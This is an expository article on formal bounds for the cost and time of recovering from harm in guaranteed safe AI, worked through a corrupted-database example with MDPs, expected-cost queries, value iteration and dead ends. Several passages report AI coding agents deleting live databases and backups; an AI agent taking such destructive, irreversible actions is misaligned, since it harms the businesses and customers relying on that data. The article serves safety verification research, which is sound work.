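# Expected-cost and tail-risk bounds on recovery from harm

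## What is limited when a specification limits recovery from harm?

A bound on recovery from harm is a requirement in an AI system's safety specification. It limits the amount of money, effort or time needed to undo or repair damage the system has caused, whereas most safety requirements limit the chance that damage happens. Because nobody knows beforehand how a repair will go, this amount is random, so the specification has to limit some feature of its distribution, such as its average or a value it rarely exceeds. The choice of feature matters because two sensible features can rank the same two repair plans in opposite orders.

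### Guaranteed safe AI

Requirements of this kind fit into guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches with three parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a world model as a mathematical description of how the AI system's environment may change, including in response to what the system does. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces evidence that others can audit. Ideally that evidence is a proof, but it may instead be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. Formally, a specification takes a policy (the rule by which the system acts) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates.

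*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, included this approach but judged that the methods of the time could not support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Work on the missing methods continues. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that agents learn from experience and that can still be analysed formally. The repair of a single database is much simpler to model than the behaviour of a frontier system, so it is a reasonable place to start.

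A specification that already limits the chance of harm still has reason to limit recovery, because a bound on probability ignores how long the harm lasts. Suppose a verifier proves that an agent will corrupt a customer database with probability at most one in a thousand per year. The proof counts a database restored within hours and one lost permanently as the same violation. Some harm will also happen despite such a bound. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a routine update from a vendor's official server, which attackers have taken over unnoticed. Every step looks safe, but the machine ends up in a botnet. Dalrymple and colleagues also make room for recovery. They want a trustworthy backup system that can move things to a safe state when the main controller has to stop, since simply switching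 off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

Another requirement is that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that pressure to optimise can stop. A recovery bound meets this requirement because any plan within the limit is good enough, whereas an instruction to minimise the cost of recovery always leaves pressure to find a better plan.

### States, choices and costs

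The simplest world model in which recovery has a cost is a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state; these depend only on the current state, not on how the chain got there. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. In each state one or more actions are available, and the action picked sets the probabilities of the next move. A policy picks the action in each situation, and it may use the whole history so far or pick at random. Once someone fixes the policy, no open choices remain, the MDP behaves like a Markov chain, and events such as "recovered by day 10" have definite probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, set out these definitions in full, with the word "strategy" for policy. (Dalrymple and colleagues allow more general world models, which can return a whole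 set of probability distributions where the modeller cannot justify a single one.)

To describe recovery, the modeller has to mark some states as harmed and some as recovered. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with a definition of harm from the theory of causation, in which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default level and a different event in its place would have led to a better outcome. This definition is easy enough to apply to a corrupted database, but they acknowledge that applying it to a complex world model is hard.

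The recovered states are those that the specification counts as having undone or repaired the harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes exact restoration from compensation, which leaves some limited difference that the responsible party accepts. Exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be written back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. In the paper's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy of the whole file returned the original contents but erased whatever a colleague had legitimately written since. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created could also delete a new row that someone else had added, while leaving the database looking exactly as it did before the agent touched it.

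If a repair returns a database to its earlier state but erases work added since then, it succeeds under a definition of "recovered" that requires only a match with the earlier state, but does a second harm under one that requires nobody's work to be missing. A looser definition lowers the calculated cost of recovery without changing the actual outcome, so a bound is only as useful as its definition of which states count as recovered.

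The recovery cost, C, is the total cost accumulated from the harmed state until the chain first reaches a recovered state. Each step adds a non-negative amount, such as wages, cloud charges or hours of effort. If every step costs one unit, C is the number of steps, which is the recovery time. If the chain never reaches a recovered state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues set C to infinity. C does not include what people suffer while they wait, unless the modeller quantifies it and adds it to the step costs. Waghmare and Sufi similarly warn that a reversible action may still do serious harm in the meantime.

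The tail of C is the probability P(C > c) that C exceeds c, as a function of c for large c. It describes how likely a recovery is to have a very high cost.

### Two plans for a corrupted database

An AI agent corrupts a company's database, and the company can recover in one of two ways. Each step of the model is a day and costs one unit, so C is the recovery time in days.

Plan A restores the database from its backup. With probability 0.99 this works and takes one day. Otherwise the backup is useless and the company begins a manual rebuild, which finishes on each later day with probability 0.001. Plan B is a fixed procedure that always takes 15 days. A company that has started one plan cannot switch to the other.

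Under Plan A, the Markov chain has three states: corrupted, rebuilding and recovered. From corrupted, it moves to recovered with probability 0.99 and to rebuilding with probability 0.01. From rebuilding, it moves to recovered with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays put. Plan B is a sequence of 15 moves, each with probability 1. Together the plans form an MDP with one real decision, on the first morning. Plans A and B are its two deterministic policies.

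For Plan A to be unfinished after c days, the restore must fail and the rebuild must then miss c − 1 days in a row. For every whole number of days c from 1 upwards, that gives

P(C > c) = 0.01 × 0.999^(c − 1).

For Plan B the same probability is 1 up to day 14 and 0 from day 15 on.

| Days c | Plan A: P(C > c) | Plan B: P(C > c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 1 |
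| 15 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 365 | 0.0069 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0 |
| 3,650 | 0.0003 | 0 |

On a chart, Plan B is a single spike at day 15. Plan A is a tall spike at day 1, with the remaining 1% of the probability spread over years, so thinly that no later day has a probability above 1 in 100,000. This tail is easy to miss on the chart, but about half of all rebuilds take longer than 690 days, and roughly 3 incidents in 10,000 are still open after a decade.

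The probabilities are invented, and the constant 0.001 is crude because it makes a rebuild no closer to finishing after a year than on its first day. That suits a search for lost records better than steady retyping. Still, both branches of Plan A have counterparts in real incidents. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, describes how a coding agent deleted a course platform's live database and its automated backup snapshots. Support staff at Amazon Web Services found a snapshot that the owner could not see, and the data was restored after about 24 hours. While waiting, the owner had to consider that the data might be permanently lost. The faster support also added about 10% to the owner's cloud costs. Such a charge can continue after the repair, but C includes only costs up to the first recovered state.

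PocketOS waited two days for its data after an agent deleted its database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In the meantime, it worked from a three-month-old backup and helped customers piece their bookings together from payment records and emails. The long branch looks more like the case in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A finished season of a Swedish competition show was deleted, the backup system failed, and the makers had to recut the season from raw footage. Sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor".

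### Four kinds of bound

A specification can limit C in at least four ways. In each, b is the limit, in days or in money.

- An expected-cost bound requires the probability-weighted average of C to be at most b.
- A bound on cost-bounded reachability requires the probability of recovering within the budget b to be at least some stated figure.
- A quantile bound, also known as a value-at-risk bound, requires the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability, such as 99%, to be at most b.
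- A bound on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) requires the average of C over a stated worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, to be at most b.

The formal definition of a specification in guaranteed safe AI requires a value between 0 and 1. The probability of recovering within a budget is already such a value. Expected cost, quantiles and CVaR are amounts of time or money, and some of them can be infinite, so the specification compares the amount with the limit b and returns 1 if it is within the limit and 0 if it is not.

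### A bound belongs to a model and a policy

A verifier can establish the theorem "In this model, under Plan B, C is at most 15 with probability 1", but not the prediction that the real database will be back within 15 days.

Such a statement is ambiguous if it leaves out the policy. In the logic that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, an MDP satisfies a bound only if the bound holds under every policy. The database MDP would then fail a strict 15-day limit because Plan A can break it, even though Plan B always meets it. Finding one policy that meets the bound is a separate task, which they call strategy synthesis. Requiring the bound to hold under every policy makes sense when someone else, such as an attacker, makes the choices. When the recovering system makes the choices itself, one policy that meets the bound is enough, provided the system follows it.

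The dependence on the model is harder to deal with. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to rely on. For Plan A, for example, a model that always predicted recovery in one day would be right 99 times in 100 but would miss the entire tail. The 0.001 figure is also the hardest to check, since a team that had watched a hundred restores would expect to have seen only one rebuild. If the true figure were 0.0005, the probability of being unfinished after one day would stay at 0.01, but after 1,000 days it would be about 0.0061 instead of 0.0037.

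Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for discounting a guarantee when the model may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001 per day, this bound is 0.985 for a proof about the 15 days of Plan B, but only 0.37 for one about the first 1,000 days of Plan A. As a safeguard, they propose watching for signs that the model is inaccurate while the system runs. One such check is easy to do for a database. After the deletion, alexeyondata set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup to a fresh database and runs a query on it, which tests the assumption behind the 0.99 before anyone has to rely on it.

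## How is the expected cost of recovery specified and computed?

Probabilistic model checking, the automated analysis of Markov chains and MDPs against formal requirements, has a standard notation for expected-cost bounds. In this notation, a limit of 12 days on the expected recovery time of the database looks like this:

R≤12 [F recovered]

F means "eventually", and R compares an expected total with the limit. The formula is true in a state if the expected cost of getting from there to a recovered state is at most 12.

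### The expected-reward operator

The R operator applies to any non-negative quantity that builds up as a system runs, such as energy used or messages lost. R stands for "reward", the literature's term for all such quantities, even when they are costs. In a recovery bound the reward is always a cost, such as the wages and downtime of a repair, so lower values are better.

The operator extends PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. PCTL has an operator P for probabilities. For example, P≥0.99 [F recovered] requires that recovery eventually happens with probability at least 0.99. It has no way to express an average. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe the extension that adds one. The modeller attaches a cost to each state, which the chain pays for every step it spends there, and a cost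 to each transition, which it pays on making that move. These payments add up to the recovery cost C, and the formula limits the expectation of C. (If there is any chance of never recovering, the expectation is infinite.)

The same extension includes a similar-looking formula, R≤r [C≤k], where C means "cumulative". It limits the expected cost of the first k steps, whether or not the system recovers in that time. With a cost of one unit per day, every plan satisfies R≤30 [C≤30], even one that never finishes, so this formula cannot replace a bound on recovery.

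The query R=? returns the expected cost itself, which is often more useful than the yes or no returned by R≤12. In an MDP the expected cost depends on the policy, so Rmin=? returns the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves and Rmax=? returns the highest. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) run both queries on a children's board game and find that it lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on the players' choices.

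For the database, Rmin is 11 days, under Plan A, and Rmax is 15 days, under Plan B. R≤12 [F recovered] is therefore false if it must hold for every policy. But a company that chooses its own plan can compare the limit with Rmin, and can meet it by choosing Plan A.

### The equations for a Markov chain

The figures of 11 and 15 days come from first-step analysis, which splits the expected cost into the cost of the next step and the cost of everything after it. Since the future of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, the second part is just the expected cost from whichever state comes next. Write x(s) for the expected recovery cost from state s, c(s) for the cost of a step from s, and P(s, t) for the probability of moving from s to t. Then x(s) = 0 in every recovered state, and in every other state

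x(s) = c(s) + Σ P(s, t) · x(t),

where the sum runs over all states t. This gives one equation and one unknown per state. For Plan A the equations are

x(rebuilding) = 1 + 0.999 · x(rebuilding) + 0.001 · 0

x(corrupted) = 1 + 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · x(rebuilding).

The first equation simplifies to 0.001 · x(rebuilding) = 1, so a rebuild takes 1,000 days on average once it has begun. Substituting this into the second equation gives an expected recovery time of 1 + 10 = 11 days from the start. Under Plan B, each state is one day further from recovery than the next, so the expected time from the start is 15 days. By expected cost, Plan A is better by four days.

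Plan A's lead depends on q, the daily chance of finishing a rebuild, which is hard to check because rebuilds are rare. Plan A has an expected cost of 1 + 0.01/q days. If q is 0.0005 instead of 0.001, that cost rises from 11 days to 21 and Plan B is better. The plans have equal expected costs when q is about 0.0007.

The same method works for larger models, but it requires a computer. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, a model checker first searches the graph of possible moves for the states from which recovery is certain, then solves the linear equations for those states. Gaussian elimination can solve them directly, but for large models the tools usually use iterative methods, which improve an approximate solution round by round.

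### Choosing the cheapest policy

When there are choices to make, the task becomes a stochastic shortest path problem: find a policy that reaches a goal set at the least expected total cost. The name comes from route planning. The traveller picks a road at each junction, but chance has a say in where the road leads. If c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that this action leads to t, the least expected costs satisfy the Bellman equation

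x(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t) ],

again with x(s) = 0 in the recovered states. This is first-step analysis with a minimum over the available actions. On the first morning of the database incident it becomes

x(corrupted) = min { 1 + 0.01 · 1,000, 1 + 14 } = min { 11, 15 } = 11.

The best policy can be memoryless, meaning that it picks its action from the current state alone. Costs already incurred add a fixed amount to the expected total, whatever happens next. Two histories that end in the same state therefore leave the same problem, and the same action is best after both. Picking at random does not help either, because a weighted average of two expected costs, such as 11 and 15, is never below the smaller one. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, note that there is always a memoryless policy that attains the minimum expected cost, and one that attains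 the maximum. This guarantee fails with a fixed budget, because the best action may depend on how much of the budget is left.

The Bellman equation can have false solutions, however. Suppose that a day costs one unit only if someone works on the repair, and that the company has a third option of leaving the database corrupted for a day at no charge. The equation becomes

x(corrupted) = min { 11, 15, x(corrupted) },

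and every number up to 11 solves it, including 0. The solution 0 corresponds to postponing the repair for ever, which costs nothing and never recovers anything.

In 1991, the control theorists Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave two conditions that rule this out. They call a memoryless policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The conditions are that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. Under both conditions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, which gives the minimum expected cost from each state, and any policy that picks a minimising action in each state is optimal. Free postponement violates the second condition. Charging any positive amount per day of delay restores it, which is a good reason to include a charge for delay even in a specification that is mainly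 about money.

### Linear programming and value iteration

One way to solve the Bellman equation is to turn the minimum into a list of inequalities. For every state and every action, require

x(s) ≤ c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t),

and look for the largest values that satisfy all of them. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For the database, the inequality for the rebuild caps x(rebuilding) at 1,000, and the two actions on the first morning cap x(corrupted) at 11 and 15, so the largest possible value is 11.

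Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. Most tools instead use value iteration. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that value iteration can take exponential time in the worst case. So can policy iteration, which solves the linear equations for one policy, switches to better actions where it finds them, and repeats. In their experiments on three sets of benchmarks, though, value iteration was a sensible default, while other algorithms did better in particular settings.

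Value iteration starts with x(s) = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After k rounds, x(s) is the least expected cost of the first k steps, so the values rise towards the answer from below. For the rebuild, the values are 1, 1.999, 2.997 and so on, given by 1,000 · (1 − 0.999^k). In the example with free postponement, x(corrupted) would stay at 0, so a tool has to deal with such loops before it starts iterating.

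### Stopping at the right time

Since the values only approach the answer, the program needs a rule for when to stop. Usually, it stops when a round changes the values very little. The model checker PRISM, for example, stops by default when the largest relative change falls below one in a million.

For Plan A, this rule would stop the computation after about 6,900 rounds, with x(rebuilding) at 999.0 and x(corrupted) at 10.99. x(rebuilding) is then off by one part in a thousand, although the threshold was one in a million. Each round removes only 0.1% of the remaining error, so when the change is small enough to stop the computation, the error is still about a thousand times larger than the change.

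An error of 0.01 days is harmless, but the error can be much larger in slower models. A repair modeled in one-second steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of finishing in each step, has a true expected length of a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The same rule would stop at about half of that, 5.8 days, and the repair would wrongly pass a limit of one week. PRISM would first report an error at its default cap of 10,000 rounds, but a user can raise the cap. Value iteration from zero always errs on the low side, which is the dangerous side when checking an upper limit on cost.

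This has happened with real tools. Quatmann and Katoen built a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a goal is exactly 0.75. With the threshold at one in a million, both PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, returned 0.7248. A threshold a hundred times smaller gave 0.7497, but the output didn't show how far off either answer was.

Interval iteration fixes this problem by running the same computation twice, once from values known to be too low and once from values known to be too high. The true answer always lies between the two, and the program stops when they are close enough. Suppose the upper run for Plan A starts with 2,000 days for the rebuild. After 6,900 rounds, the two runs put the rebuild between 999 and 1,001 days and the whole recovery between 10.99 and 11.01 days. If the program only had to check the limit of 12 days, it could stop after about 2,300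 rounds, when the upper value for the whole recovery drops below 12.

For probabilities, 0 and 1 are always safe starting values, but a safe upper value for an expected cost is harder to find because nobody knows beforehand how large the cost might be. Quatmann and Katoen credit Christel Baier and colleagues with a solution that uses the model's graph to bound the average number of times a run visits each state. Their own method, sound value iteration, needs no upper starting value because it derives both bounds from the probability that a run is still going after k steps. It was also about 20% faster on average in their tests. A third variant, optimistic value iteration, runs from below, guesses an upper value slightly above the result, and checks whether the guess is valid.

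### Checking the result without trusting the tool

Two-sided methods remove the error in the stopping rule, but the software may still have bugs or rounding errors. Earlier work found that model checkers sometimes fall short of their stated accuracy. In response, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) prove an implementation correct in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*.

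A different approach is to have the tool produce a certificate, a short proof that a simpler program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed such certificates for expected costs. To prove that an expected cost is at most 12 days, the tool supplies a number x(s) for each state, and the checker confirms that c(s) + Σ P(s, t) · x(t) is no larger than x(s). For Plan A, 12 for corrupted and 1,050 for rebuilding will do:

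1 + 0.01 · 1,050 = 11.5 ≤ 12

1 + 0.999 · 1,050 = 1,049.95 ≤ 1,050.

The numbers need not be the exact expected costs, so approximate values can still yield a rigorous proof. Guaranteed safe AI requires a verifier to produce this kind of evidence because an outsider can check it without rerunning the analysis.

The certificate also contains a second list of numbers to guard against false solutions such as the 0 above. For each state with a finite claimed cost, the list gives a finite bound on the distance to recovery, counting only actions with costs low enough to support the claim. In the example with free postponement, only waiting supports a cost of 0, and waiting never brings the database closer to recovery, so the checker rejects the claim.

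Chatterjee and colleagues added the method to Storm and used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a separate certificate checker. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, while exact policy iteration, which calculates with fractions instead of rounded decimals, produced only valid ones. Between them, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Generating a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually hit the 15-minute time limit for models with more than ten million.

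### What PRISM and Storm support

Both tools compute the expected cost of reaching a goal in Markov chains and MDPs, and both accept the queries R=?, Rmin=? and Rmax=?. In PRISM 4.10.1, value iteration with the one-sided stopping rule is still the default for MDPs, and the user has to switch on interval iteration. PRISM also supports exact arithmetic, but only for relatively small models. With its default settings, it can handle between ten million and a hundred million states on a typical PC.

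Storm offers value iteration, policy iteration and optimistic value iteration, with a default precision of one in a million. It also supports exact arithmetic, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) report in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. Anyone using either tool to check a safety specification should select a two-sided or exact method instead of the default.

A model can have several cost structures, so a specification can set separate limits on days and on money. PRISM can also look for a single policy that meets both limits, or minimise one expected cost while keeping the other below a limit. Separate Rmin queries cannot establish that one policy meets both limits, because the fastest policy and the cheapest policy may be different.

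When a probability is uncertain, the modeller can use an interval MDP, which takes a range instead of a single value, and the tool computes the best and worst results over that range. PRISM supports this for expected costs. If the daily chance of finishing the rebuild lies anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.002, Plan A has an expected cost between 6 and 21 days, while Plan B stays at 15, so Plan B is now better in the worst case. Such ranges can have a large effect. In the board game that Volk and colleagues analyse, changing the dice probabilities by 1/36 affected the chance of winning much more than the players' strategy did.

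### Why the expectation is convenient

The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs of its parts, even when the parts depend on each other, whereas quantiles do not generally add in this way. If three databases fail and the company uses Plan A for each, the expected total is 33 days of repair, even if a single storage fault tends to ruin all three backups together. A specification can therefore divide one budget among several systems, or among the stages of a repair, and check each part separately.

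The same property keeps the computation small. Because past costs add to future ones, the Bellman equation needs only one number per state and no record of what the repair has cost so far. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) lists the stochastic shortest path problem among those solvable in polynomial time. If the specification instead limits the probability of exceeding a budget, the cost so far matters. Deciding whether some policy meets such a limit is PSPACE-hard, so it very probably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

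## What does an expected cost mean if recovery may never come?

Plan A can take decades, but its rebuild finishes with probability 1, so its expected cost is finite. In practice, though, some data is never recovered. Suppose that one failed restore in a hundred leaves nothing to rebuild from. On the first day, Plan A now leads to the recovered state with probability 0.99, to the rebuilding state with probability 0.0099, and to a fourth state, lost, with probability 0.0001. Nothing leads out of the lost state, so no policy can reach the goal from it, and planning researchers call it a dead end.

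The expected recovery cost of this version of Plan A is infinite, because one database in 10,000 has an infinite C and any positive probability times infinity is infinity. It would still be infinite if the other 9,999 databases came back within a minute, or if the chance of loss were one in a billion.

### Why the tools return infinity

The same rule appears in *Reward-based properties*, the PRISM manual page for the R operator. PRISM's developers describe it as a design choice, made because a run (one complete course of events in the model) that never reaches its target usually keeps accumulating cost for ever, as it does when the cost is time.

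In an MDP, Rmin is finite exactly when some policy recovers with probability 1, and Rmax is finite exactly when every policy does. Adding the lost cases, which are one in 10,000, reverses the ranking of the two database plans, because Plan B is now the only one that always recovers. Rmin rises from 11 days to 15, and Rmax is infinite.

For a safety specification this strictness has a use, since no plan that might lose the database for good can pass a finite limit on expected cost. But infinity cannot rank the plans that fail. If Plan B were unavailable, a plan that loses one database in 10,000 and a plan that loses half of them would both score infinity. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if death has an infinite cost, expected cost cannot help the climbers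 choose a route. (A 99% quantile stays finite for Plan A with lost cases, because it ignores the worst 1%, while CVaR becomes infinite too.)

An infinite expectation is also easy to miss in a simulation. There is about a 90% chance that none of a thousand simulated runs of Plan A would lose the database, and their average would then be around 11 days. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that a simulation tool has to rule out traps that contain no goal state before it can treat an expected cost as finite.

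In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues let the user choose what value to assign a run that never reaches the target: infinity, zero, or the cost it accumulates. They recommend infinity for minimising completion time and the accumulated cost for resource use, which matters whether or not the task finishes. Zero suits a reward that someone wants to maximise, because it removes the incentive to avoid the target forever.

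Discounting also keeps the total cost finite, by giving each day's cost a fixed fraction of the previous day's weight. With a factor of 0.99 and a cost of one unit per day, a database that never comes back costs 100 units, and one that takes 1,000 days on average to rebuild costs about 91. Permanent loss therefore looks only slightly worse than a slow repair. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, objects that discounting may select policies that do not maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

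### Averaging over the recovered runs

The conditional expectation is the average of C over the runs that recover. For Plan A with lost cases it is

(0.99 · 1 + 0.0099 · 1,001) / 0.9999 = 10.90 days.

This is slightly less than the 11 days of the original Plan A, although the only change was to turn some slow recoveries into permanent losses.

A policy can lower the conditional expectation by giving up on hard cases. If the company abandons every rebuild as soon as the restore fails, every database it recovers takes one day, so the conditional expectation falls from eleven days to one, even though the company recovers fewer databases.

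A short calculation shows how a limit on the conditional expectation treats these cases. Let p be the probability of recovery and E₀ the expected cost with lost runs counted as zero, so that the conditional expectation is E₀/p. The requirement E₀/p ≤ b is then equivalent to

E₀ + (1 − p) · b ≤ b.

The left-hand side is an ordinary average in which every lost run counts as b. With a 12-day limit on the conditional expectation, a permanently lost database therefore counts the same as one that came back on day 12.

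### Counting lost runs as zero

Researchers use E₀ as a measure in its own right and call it the partial expectation. Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, recommend it when a system accumulates a reward but collects it only on reaching the goal. Maximising the partial expectation favours policies that reach the goal with high probability, whereas a policy that maximises the conditional expectation might reach it very rarely.

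With costs, the incentive is reversed, because a lost run counts as zero and no recovery can cost less than that. Abandoning the database on the first morning therefore gives a partial expectation of 0, the best possible score.

| Policy, with lost cases | Probability of recovery | Expected cost | Conditional expectation | Partial expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Plan A, finishing rebuilds | 0.9999 | infinite | 10.90 | 10.90 |
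| Plan A, abandoning rebuilds | 0.99 | infinite | 1 | 0.99 |

The last two measures rank the policies in the reverse order of their probability of recovery. They can describe how long successful recoveries take, but neither is safe as the only limit on a system that can choose to give up.

### Computing the conditional and partial versions

Once the policy is fixed, both measures are easy to compute. Write p(s) for the probability of recovery from state s. The partial expectation y(s) is 0 in recovered and lost states, and elsewhere it satisfies

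y(s) = c(s) · p(s) + Σ P(s, t) · y(t).

This is first-step analysis, except that each step's cost is weighted by the probability that the run eventually recovers. Dividing y(s) by p(s) gives the conditional expectation. Piribauer and Baier note that both y(s) and the conditional expectation can be computed in polynomial time in a Markov chain.

Finding the best or worst policy is much harder. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies the highest conditional expectation that any policy can produce, which is the figure needed for a bound that holds under every policy. In the paper's example, a coin toss selects one of two branches. The first reaches the goal at a cost of r. In the second, each round offers a choice between going straight to the goal at no further cost and gambling. Half the time, a gamble fails for good. Otherwise,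 it adds one unit of cost and leads back to the same choice. The policy with the highest conditional expectation gambles exactly r + 2 times and then goes to the goal.

That policy has to track how many times it has gambled, so a memoryless policy cannot match it. The right number of gambles also depends on r, a cost in a branch that the run can no longer enter, so the Bellman equation does not apply. The cost r matters because each surviving run changes the average over all surviving runs, so whether a run is worth keeping alive depends on the costs of the others.

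For non-negative costs, Baier and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether the highest conditional expectation is finite, and an exponential-time algorithm for computing its value. Deciding whether this value exceeds a threshold is PSPACE-hard, even in models without cycles. The highest partial expectation can also be computed in exponential time, and comparing it with a threshold is PSPACE-hard.

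A company choosing its own plan needs the lowest value instead. Baier and colleagues solved this problem for the conditional expectation, but only in models without cycles. Piribauer and Baier then covered the general case by allowing negative costs, since minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. Their method approximates the optimum to any desired accuracy in exponential time.

If a model mixes positive and negative costs, for example because an insurer pays out during the repair, the optimum can be irrational and the best policy may need unlimited memory. In their 2024 paper, Piribauer and Baier showed that an exact algorithm for comparing the optimum with a threshold in such models would also solve the Positivity problem, the problem of deciding whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative. At the time, nobody knew whether any algorithm could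 do this in general.

### Putting a price on giving up

Another fix is to charge a finite penalty, D, for a database that is never recovered. Kolobov and colleagues found that charging D when the run enters a dead end can make a state with some chance of recovery cost more than a state with none. Suppose that D is 100 and that a last rescue attempt costs 1.01 and works one time in a hundred. The expected cost before the attempt is 1.01 + 0.99 · 100 = 100.01, which is more than the 100 charged at a dead end.

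Their solution is to let the policy give up in any state by paying D. The Bellman equation becomes

x(s) = min { D, min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t) ] }.

This is equivalent to adding to every state an action that costs D and leads straight to the goal. The result is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, so the standard algorithms apply. Here, D can be read as the price of the compensation that the specification allows in place of the data.

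If D is less than the 1,000 days that a rebuild takes on average, the best policy under the original Plan A abandons every rebuild, and the expected cost is 1 + 0.01 · D. If D is 500, for example, the expected cost is 6 days. The company would then meet a 12-day limit while giving up on one database in a hundred, even though it could have rebuilt every database it gave up on.

With the lost cases included and Plan B available, the best policy changes twice as D grows:

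| Penalty D, in days | Best policy | Expected cost, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1,000 | Plan A, abandoning rebuilds | 1 + 0.01 · D |
| 1,000 to 41,000 | Plan A, finishing rebuilds | 10.9 + 0.0001 · D |
| above 41,000 | Plan B | 15 |

The choice of D is therefore an ethical decision about whose losses count. Suppose a day of rebuilding costs $500. A company that counts only its own loss of $200,000 will set D at 400 days and abandon the rebuilds. If the customers' losses bring the total to $1 million, D is 2,000 days and the company should finish them. Neither figure is mathematically preferable, but stating D in the specification at least lets others dispute the judgement.

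Even after D is chosen, a limit on the penalised cost does not determine the probability of recovery. At D = 1,000 in the original Plan A, finishing the rebuilds and abandoning them both have a penalised cost of 11 days, but finishing them recovers every database, while abandoning them loses 1% of the databases. Kolobov and colleagues construct a similar tie between a policy that always reaches the goal and one that reaches it half the time.

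### Recovery first, cost second

A lexicographic objective avoids choosing D by first maximising the probability of recovery, then minimising the cost among the policies that achieve that maximum. Kolobov and colleagues proposed this in 2012, as did Teichteil-Königsbuch. For the database, it selects Plan B.

The computation has two stages. The first finds the highest probability of recovery from each state, p*(s), and discards every action that does not achieve it. The second replaces each transition probability P(s, a, t) with P(s, a, t) · p*(t) / p*(s), which is the probability of that move given that the run will recover. This removes the dead ends and leaves an ordinary shortest path problem. Without Plan B, the chance of moving from corrupted to rebuilding would become 0.0099 / 0.9999, and the expected cost would be 10.90 days, the same conditional expectation as before. Minimising the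 conditional expectation is safe here because no policy can lower it by giving up on a recoverable database. It is also easier than minimising it over all policies, because a memoryless policy is enough and the computation takes polynomial time.

Researchers differ on how to treat the runs that fail anyway. According to *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), the criterion of Kolobov and colleagues counts the cost of these runs as zero, while a later criterion includes their costs until the goal is out of reach. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux developed the later one in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017). Their criterion suits recovery from harm better, because three years of work on recovering a database are a cost even if the database turns out to be irretrievable.

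Kolobov and colleagues prove that a lexicographic objective has the same optimal policies as a large enough finite penalty D. For the database, D must exceed 41,000 days, or 112 years. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find this threshold in advance, but a guess of 500 was high enough in all 21 of their benchmark problems, and solving the penalised version was at least ten times faster than solving the lexicographic one. For the database, 500 is far too low and would lead the company to abandon every rebuild.

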